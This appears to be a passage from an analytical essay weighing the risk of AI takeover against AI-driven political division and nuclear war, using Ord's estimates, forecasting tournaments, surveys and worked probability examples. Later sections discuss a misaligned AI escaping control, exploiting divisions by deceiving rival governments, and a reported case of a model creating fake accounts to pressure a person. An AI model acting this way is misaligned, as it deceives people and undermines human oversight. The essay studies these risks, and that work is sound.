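Ord's estimate for nuclear war is so low because he counts only catastrophes that end humanity's prospects. A world with a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war would probably have one within the century, but he expects humanity to survive nearly all such wars. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics hundreds of times higher than the risk from natural ones because someone may try to make a disease as deadly as possible, whereas natural selection doesn't favor a germ that kills everyone it could infect.

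Ord's AI figure combines two estimates, a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. The progress of 2026 makes it easier to believe that such AI will almost certainly arrive by 2120. Someone who believes that and keeps Ord's second estimate would put the risk at about 20 percent.

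In February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenarios and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after supplying about 45 percent of the field's money. For pandemics and AI, he saw both good and bad developments. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, for example, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

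Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could overturn the ranking of AI above engineered pandemics, because tripling the 1 in 30 estimate for pandemics gives 1 in 10, the same as the estimate for AI. AI would still rank well above nuclear war. Even if the risk were 3 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for AI, AI would be about eleven times as likely to end humanity's prospects.

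The errors could be much larger, though. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) finds a factor-of-three margin of error surprisingly confident for this subject. The post also notes that "unaligned AI" could mean only systems that seize power or could also include people misusing obedient ones. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that a more skeptical approach to unprecedented events could lower the total from one in six to one in 1,000.

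### "The least of our worries"

The Spectator (2025) ran a book review headlined *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*. The magazine listed solar storms, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter, biowarfare and asteroid strikes as "far more likely to destroy the planet".

Most of that list is hard to defend. Our species has survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried even a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. Wiblin and colleagues discuss this argument with Ord, who concludes that the natural risk is less than one in 2,000 per century. Solar storms are a partial exception, since they threaten power grids that earlier humans didn't have, but losing power would not by itself end civilization permanently.

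Nuclear winter and biowarfare are better examples because people created those dangers recently, so surviving the Stone Age is no evidence about them. They may well be more likely than an AI takeover to cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. But they are more likely to cause an existential catastrophe only if the risk from AI is much lower than Ord's estimate or the risk from biowarfare is much higher. General skepticism about such estimates doesn't support either conclusion, because it lowers the estimate for biowarfare too.

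Humans could destroy themselves with nuclear weapons, but that doesn't make AI safe. Faulty brakes are still dangerous to a heavy smoker, even though smoking could kill him first. Anyone who thinks the fear of AI is misplaced needs a separate reason to expect AI to stay under control.

Ball's complaint about where the warnings come from is not such a reason, so it can't support his headline's claim that we will all die, "but not from AI".

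A more practical argument is that governments have limited time and are neglecting a nuclear danger everyone understands. The collapse in funding for work to reduce that danger makes this a serious concern. But it is a reason to restore the funding, which a country could do while also keeping its AI companies under control.

### AI as an addition to the danger

John Feffer, a foreign policy writer, also seems at first to dismiss the fear of AI. In *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?*, Feffer (2026) writes that people who worry about a takeover are describing "what a malevolent human has already done in the United States". He means Trump, whom he accuses of lying, cheating and taking over democratic institutions. Trump's supporters would reject this description. Even if it is accurate, an American president can lose an election and must eventually leave office, whereas the takeover that worries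 Carlsmith is permanent.

Feffer still considers AI dangerous. He calls Amodei's proposal to slow down "eminently sensible" and fears that it may come too late. He doubts that people who failed to restrain Trump can restrain AI, especially when companies are competing for profit and armies for advantage. His precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic technology. The Soviet Union, which was slightly behind in developing that technology, rejected the plan, and an arms race followed. In this argument, the human failings that could destroy us without AI also make AI more dangerous.

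Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, gives a longer history of those failings in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a book about societies that a few people run by dominating the rest. He calls these societies Goliaths. As a Goliath's rulers grow richer, they compete with one another and everyone else has less reason to defend the system, until a drought or an invasion can bring it down. In El Podcast's notes on an interview with Kemp, inequality is the "engine of fragility" and AI is an "accelerant", alongside surveillance and autonomous weapons.

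Kemp also argues that ordinary people sometimes lived better after an empire fell, but he expects a modern collapse to be much worse, partly because of nuclear weapons. If he is right about inequality, many societies were heading for severe division before chatbots existed. AI could deepen that division by concentrating wealth further, but the inequality would remain without AI.

### How much does AI add?

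If AI affects the danger only by making severe division more likely, the risk it adds is the product of two differences:

**added risk = (d₁ − d₀) × (c₁ − c₀)**

Here d₁ is the chance of severe division with AI, and d₀ is the chance without it. The chance of catastrophe is c₁ if severe division happens and c₀ if it doesn't.

These numbers are invented to show how the formula works for a global catastrophe in the next ten years. AI raises the chance of severe division from 30 to 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent with severe division and 1 percent without it.

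- Without AI, the total risk is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%.
- With AI, it is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%.
- AI therefore adds 0.4 percentage points, which is also what the formula gives: 0.2 × 2%.

On numbers like these, ordinary causes of catastrophe would create four fifths of the risk even without AI-driven division, so AI-driven division is not the main danger to humanity.

The risk that AI adds could still be very important. A global catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so an extra 0.4 percent chance of one amounts to more than three million expected deaths. AI's contribution is also a large share of the risk from division. The total risk is 2 percent, and it would be 1 percent if severe division never happened, so division adds one percentage point, of which AI is responsible for 0.4.

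The 1.6 percent figure also doesn't measure the risk of takeover, which the formula leaves out. The risks of nuclear war and takeover could both be very high.

The same remedy can also reduce both the baseline risk and the risk AI adds. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the contributions of different risk factors don't have to add up to the total risk, because they overlap. A nuclear war that grew out of AI-made hatred would need both the hatred and the weapons, so removing either would prevent it. In the example, suppose arms control halved the chance of catastrophe both with and without severe division. Without any action on AI, the total would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the part AI adds would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points.

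The result is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that AI changes only the chance of division. Suppose AI also made a divided world more dangerous, for example by helping people build weapons, and this raised c₁ from 3 to 4 percent. The total with AI would then be 2.5 percent, and AI would add 0.9 points, more than twice as much as before. The second assumption is that division causes the difference between 1 and 3 percent. Divided countries are often poor, badly governed or already at war, and some of their extra danger would remain even if people stopped hating each other.

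The added risk can also be negative. If AI lowered the chance of severe division from 30 to 20 percent, perhaps through chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, the total would fall from 1.6 to 1.4 percent.

### Could AI lower the danger?

Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case that going without advanced AI is also dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity remains exposed to war and new weapons. A superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases, stop aging, help countries avoid war, and defend people against engineered germs.

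In his simplest model, he calculates when launching such a system immediately would lengthen the average life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies immediately. Launching lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

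Almost all of that result comes from curing aging, and very little from preventing wars. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. The model also counts only the interests of people alive now. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he set aside the question of which timing would minimize existential risk and may never address it.

By Ord's figures, the existential risk from everything except AI is less than 10 percent per century, or less than 0.1 percentage points per year if it is spread evenly. As a rough estimate, then, waiting a year for superintelligence would add less than 0.1 points of risk, even on the generous assumption that a successful one would end all those other dangers the moment it arrived. If the pause of six to 12 months that Christiano wants lowered the risk of takeover from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, it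 would be worth the wait. So for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, war and plague give little reason to hurry AI development. Someone who is old or seriously ill might reasonably see it differently.

A pause could do more harm than this if it went badly. Bostrom lists many ways that could happen, such as countries cheating on an agreement or moving the work into secret military programs. He also worries that AI could add to the danger before it lowers it. Just before superintelligence, weaker systems might help people make biological weapons, disrupt politics or raise the stakes between rivals enough to start a major war. If death rates change sharply in that period, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall.

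Häggström finds Bostrom's argument for developing AI quickly "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But in many of his scenarios, Bostrom favors building AI with the necessary abilities quickly and then waiting for months or a few years while researchers test and repair the actual system. That plan works only if AI companies are willing to pause at the most profitable moment in their history, and the longest wait Anthropic has promised so far is 14 days.

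## Comparing the two probabilities

Forecasters have often estimated how likely AI or nuclear war is to cause a catastrophe, but rarely how much AI-driven division adds to the danger, which is the most important number for this comparison. Their forecasts are still a useful check on invented numbers, and they show how much the ranking depends on the size of the catastrophe and on who is forecasting.

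### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants included specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan for the two groups to argue in teams, with prizes for accuracy, until they converged on good estimates, but the groups never converged.

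Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the tournament's median estimates for AI, and the organizers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives those for all causes combined. The table also includes the tournament's figures for nuclear war. All the estimates cover the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is close to the earlier definition of a global catastrophe.

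| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The specialists ranked AI first for both, though people who study AI risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried.

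The nuclear figures are an upper limit on the nuclear risk from AI-driven division rather than an estimate of it, because most of the hostility that could start a nuclear war is older than AI. If the superforecasters were right, AI-driven division can add at most 4 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe through nuclear war this century, and it probably adds much less.

### What AI researchers expect

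The largest survey of AI researchers about human extinction took place in 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. The research group AI Impacts ran it, along with versions in 2016, 2022 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. In one 2023 question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who received that version of the question was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

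This 5 percent isn't an estimate of AI takeover, because the question didn't specify who would do the harm. A researcher who feared a dictator with obedient AI could have given the same answer as one who feared rogue AI. The question also had no deadline.

According to DailyAI, 86 percent of the researchers were concerned about deepfakes and more than 70 percent about manipulation of public opinion, while between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures don't show that researchers think division is the bigger danger, because someone can be very worried about deepfakes without expecting them to cause mass death.

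In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. In mid-2024, they instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use, 9 percent misinformation and 4 percent alignment and control.

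These answers fairly reflect what was on researchers' minds in 2024, but they don't contradict the median of 5 percent. A person can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about losing a job, which seems much more likely. The answers also provide little evidence that division was a leading fear. Misinformation can cause division, but the researchers who sorted the answers had no separate category for division. They filed one respondent's worry about polarization under general effects on society, a category with 5 percent of the answers.

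#### An attempt to compare many risks at once

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks from AI would have catastrophic results by September 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

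The figure for misalignment was about 17 percent, and the figure for false information was 12.8 percent. Competition between AI developers or countries, which could lead them to release unsafe systems, was at 16.6 percent.

Those numbers are higher than the tournament's, but they cover a much broader range of outcomes. A risk counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournaments, which asked about at least 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for AI by 2030.

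The category of false information also covers only errors that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality, which are closer to AI-driven division, were separate risks. About 22 percent of all the experts put each of these two among their three greatest concerns, the same share as for dangerous AI capabilities and slightly below the 27 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. So people who study AI risk do take division seriously, but these figures don't measure how many of them expect it to kill a million people.

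Concern has grown since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some individual estimates, including Hubinger's and Christiano's, are now far above any survey's median. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). But the people who speak out are not a random sample. When researchers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer was 50.5 percent before the event began.

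### Can we trust the low estimates?

Superforecasters gave the lowest figures for AI. They have the best forecasting record in general, but they have done badly at forecasting AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

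The tournament had already shown the same weakness. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

Specialists can also be badly wrong. Todd cites the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI did so in less than two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions, across all subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, however. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*,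 the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was almost exactly right, although the forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low.

Forecasters can also underestimate how fast AI will advance without underestimating how dangerous it is. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that dangerous systems arrive within the forecast period with the chance that they then cause a catastrophe. Todd's review is evidence only about the first chance.

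Suppose a superforecaster reached 2.1 percent by giving such systems a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and a 4.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they did. If the forecaster became certain that they would arrive, the estimate would only double, to 4.2 percent, which is still about a third of the specialists' figure. An estimate for a shorter period could change far more. If the forecaster raised the chance of arrival by 2030 from 1 percent to 50 percent, the estimate for 2030 would rise fiftyfold.

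So Todd's review is a strong reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for the next few years, but a much weaker reason to distrust their figures for the century. If the systems arrive quickly, there might also be less time to prepare, which would raise the chance of catastrophe once they exist, but nobody has tested superforecasters on that.

### The break-even point

In the previous section's invented example, AI raised the chance of severe division by 20 percentage points, and severe division raised the chance of a global catastrophe by 2 points, so the added risk was 0.4 percentage points over ten years. Anyone who accepts that figure and thinks the chance of a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity in the same ten years is above 0.4 percent has to rank takeover as the more likely path.

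The tournament estimates fall on both sides of this line. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.1 percent for AI comes to about 0.3 percent per decade, and the specialists' 12 percent to about 1.6 percent. (Not every catastrophe caused by AI would be a takeover, so both are slightly generous to that route.)

However, using the superforecasters' low number for takeover while keeping 0.4 percent for division would be inconsistent. Their estimate for nuclear war from all causes, spread out in the same way, is only about 0.5 percent per decade. AI-driven division would have to account for more than half of that to match their figure for AI.

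Division adds much more risk when the threshold is a mass-casualty event, which requires only a million deaths. Suppose the chance of such an event in the next ten years is 30 percent with severe division and 15 percent without it. AI still raises the chance of severe division by 20 percentage points, so the added risk is 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points.

A takeover might kill nobody, which affects the comparison. Suppose that 60 percent of takeovers would kill at least a million people, 50 percent would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and 95 percent would be existential catastrophes, as Carlsmith estimated. Suppose also that one in ten global catastrophes caused by division would be existential, which is generous given Ord's reasons for expecting survivors to rebuild. Dividing the added risk from division by the share of takeovers that reach the same size gives the chance of takeover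 at which the two routes are equal:

| Size of catastrophe | Added risk from division | Takeover is the greater danger if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | 3% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 percent by 2070 comes to a little over 2 percent per decade if spread evenly. Someone who accepts it should expect division to be the more likely cause of a mass-casualty event and takeover the more likely cause of anything larger. Christiano's figure of nearly 10 percent for a single year would make takeover the more likely cause at every size.

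### Which numbers matter most

The 20-point increase in severe division is probably the most doubtful input. Experiments on real social media feeds found no significant effect of the algorithms on hostility between parties, and the evidence on AI propaganda is mostly about opinions. If AI raised the chance of severe division by only 5 points, the added risk of a mass-casualty event would fall from 3 percent to 0.75 percent, and takeover would be the more likely cause of such an event if its own probability were above 1.25 percent. On Carlsmith's estimate, takeover would then be the more likely path to catastrophes of all three sizes.

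The ranking can also change in the other direction. Suppose AI makes a divided world more dangerous as well as more common, for instance by helping hostile groups build weapons. If the chance of a global catastrophe with severe division rises from 3 to 5 percent, the added risk becomes 1.4 percent, and takeover has to be more than 2.8 percent likely to be the greater danger. Carlsmith's figure is lower, so division would rank above takeover as a risk of global catastrophe. But much of the increase would then come from the use of AI for weapons, which supports the broad claim about misuse more than the narrow one about division.

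A higher overall risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself change how much risk AI adds. If the chances of a mass-casualty event were 60 and 45 percent instead of 30 and 15, the difference would still be 15 points and AI would still add 3 percent. The history of war is therefore evidence for division as the more likely path only if AI-driven division makes such wars more likely.

The ranking for existential risk is much harder to reverse. Even if the added risk from division were ten times as high as estimated, takeover would still rank higher for anyone who thought it more than about 0.4 percent likely in the next decade.

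Disagreement about takeover is also much wider than any plausible disagreement about division. If AI raises the chance of severe division by 5 percentage points, and severe division raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 point, then division adds 0.05 points to the chance of catastrophe. If the increases are 40 points and 5 points, it adds 2 points, forty times as much. Serious estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a thousand or more, from 0.01 percent by 2030 to above 10 percent within a decade. Which path a person considers more likely will therefore usually depend on their view of takeover.

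Better forecasts of division would need conditional questions, such as how much more likely war between India and Pakistan would become if hostility between them got much worse. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. These forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two conditions, worse hostility or not, ever occurs.

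#### How the time span changes the answer

Division has a head start over takeover, as those who consider it the more likely path argue, but that head start may not last long. Suppose division adds 0.04 percentage points a year to the chance of a global catastrophe (the 0.4 percent spread over ten years). Suppose also that a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity is impossible until capable enough systems exist, and has a 0.2 percent chance of happening every year after that.

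The total risk from takeover then exceeds the total from division after 1.25 times the number of years it takes the systems to arrive. If they arrive in four years, takeover is the larger risk over any period longer than five years. If they arrive in ten, division remains the larger risk for periods of up to twelve and a half years. On these numbers, a forecaster who expects the systems in ten years when they will arrive in four would rank the two risks wrongly over the next decade, even with the right estimate of how dangerous the systems are.

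Over a very long period, division could again become the more likely cause of catastrophe. The danger of takeover may be concentrated in the years when people first build such systems, before anyone knows how to make them safe. If that danger totaled 2 percent and then disappeared, the danger from division would equal it after 50 years at the same yearly rate. This assumes that safe, extremely capable AI does nothing to reduce war, which seems unlikely.

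### When one danger feeds the other

The calculations so far treat division and takeover as separate, but hostility between people can make a takeover more likely. Rival companies and countries find it hard to slow AI development together, even when many of the people involved want to. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

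Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. One reason may be that satellites can photograph missile silos but not training runs. American officials may also be willing to accept considerable danger to stay ahead. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI.

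Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* makes the strongest claim about rivalry. It lists four ways a race to build superintelligence could go:

- The racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to.
- One of them wins and prevents the others from continuing.
- They destroy one another's ability to race.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

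A losing country might attack first, and racers would have little time for the careful work that control requires. The essay's conclusion that the race can end only in a catastrophic conflict or in victory for AI is too strong, because the essay's own list includes an agreement to stop. Hostile governments have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before, including during the Cold War. But the argument still shows how one rivalry could lead to either catastrophe, depending on whether a government attacks before the AI escapes control.

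A misaligned AI could also exploit existing division. It might pose as a friend to one side, or persuade each government that the other was about to attack. A divided population would struggle to agree that a takeover was happening, especially if the warnings came from the other party. Nobody has observed an AI system doing this in pursuit of power, although Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real person.

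Division might occasionally hinder a takeover. Countries that distrust each other's AI systems would buy fewer of them, so one flawed model would be less likely to run everything. This benefit, which poppinfresh also saw in rivals not copying each other's policies, is probably smaller than the harm from racing.

#### Counting the mixed cases

Because of this overlap, the ranking can depend on bookkeeping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next ten years carry these chances of a global catastrophe:

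- 0.4 percent for a war or collapse caused by AI-driven division.
- 0.3 percent for a takeover that would happen even in a friendly, united world.
- 0.5 percent for a takeover that happens only because rivals raced and neglected safety.

If the decisive act determines the category, takeover accounts for 0.8 percent and division for 0.4 percent. If the underlying cause determines it, division accounts for 0.9 percent and takeover for 0.3 percent. The ranking reverses even though both people agree on everything that could happen and on the total of 1.2 percent. Someone who counted the racing cases under both headings would get a total of 1.7 percent, which is too high.

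Even the second method doesn't necessarily favor AI-driven division, because the rivalry between the United States and China is older than modern AI. If AI was responsible for only a fifth of the racing cases, by making the two countries more hostile, 0.1 percentage points would move from takeover to division. Takeover would still be more likely, at 0.7 percent compared with 0.5 percent for division.

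Counting by cause is still useful for deciding what to work on, but the causes overlap, as Ord's risk factors do. For example, ending the rivalry or solving alignment would each remove the same 0.5 percent risk.

### Precautions that help with both

Agreements between rival governments are the clearest example of a precaution against both dangers. A reliable way for American and Chinese leaders to check alarming reports with each other would make an accidental war less likely, and it could also help them handle an AI system that had escaped control. Limits on the speed of AI development would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. The experts in the Delphi study expected that practical, affordable precautions, if governments adopted them, would cut the risk posed by competition from 16.6 to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any of the 24 risks, and the risk from misalignment to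 9 percent. They did not judge whether governments would adopt these precautions.

Platforms could also make it harder for software to pose as a crowd of people. A propagandist running an AI swarm and a misaligned agent trying to win human help both need believable fake accounts, and the same checks could stop both. But these checks would also make it harder for dissidents and whistleblowers to stay anonymous online, which they have good reasons to do.

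Backup power, food reserves and secure computer networks would help a society survive a war, a slow collapse or a limited attack by AI, but they would probably do little against an AI that had already become far more capable than its opponents. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains that gradual danger needs special attention because there may be no early accident to learn from. A serious accident might frighten the public into banning dangerous AI, as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power, but a gradually weakening society may absorb one shock after another until it suddenly can't. Banks, for example, looked sound for years before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators now test how banks would cope with sudden losses, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for the damage AI could do to social systems.

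She also points out that a rule against taking serious risks may permit every step toward either catastrophe, because releasing one slightly better AI model adds very little danger and brings obvious benefits. The rule leads to caution only if someone considers all the releases together, and politicians rarely have a reason to look that far ahead.

Other precautions help with only one of the two dangers. Better alignment makes a takeover less likely, but an AI that follows instructions will also write propaganda for anyone its makers allow to use it. A pause in development could delay dangerous systems by months or years, but propagandists would keep the models they already have. Putting all advanced AI into one closely guarded government project might make the technology easier to control but frighten rival countries. Research on how hostility spreads or how to correct false rumors would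 save lives in places like Ethiopia but do almost nothing to make a superintelligence safe.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

These separate precautions compete for limited money and researchers' time. Some critics also fear that warnings of extinction draw public attention away from present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

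The experiments had people read a few headlines in a survey, which is different from hearing about extinction for years, and they measured people's feelings, not how legislators spent their time. They also didn't test a possibility raised by O'Donovan and colleagues, that public debate dominated by extreme promises and threats leaves ordinary people feeling that they have nothing to contribute. But the experiments do make it unlikely that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI, so that each warning about takeover leaves them less worried about division.

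Funding is different, because money a foundation spends on one risk can't be spent on another. When the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear work, it left a gap that public concern did not fill. Someone choosing between a grant for alignment research and one for a crisis hotline between nuclear powers still has to decide which danger is greater, or at least which grant would reduce the total risk more.
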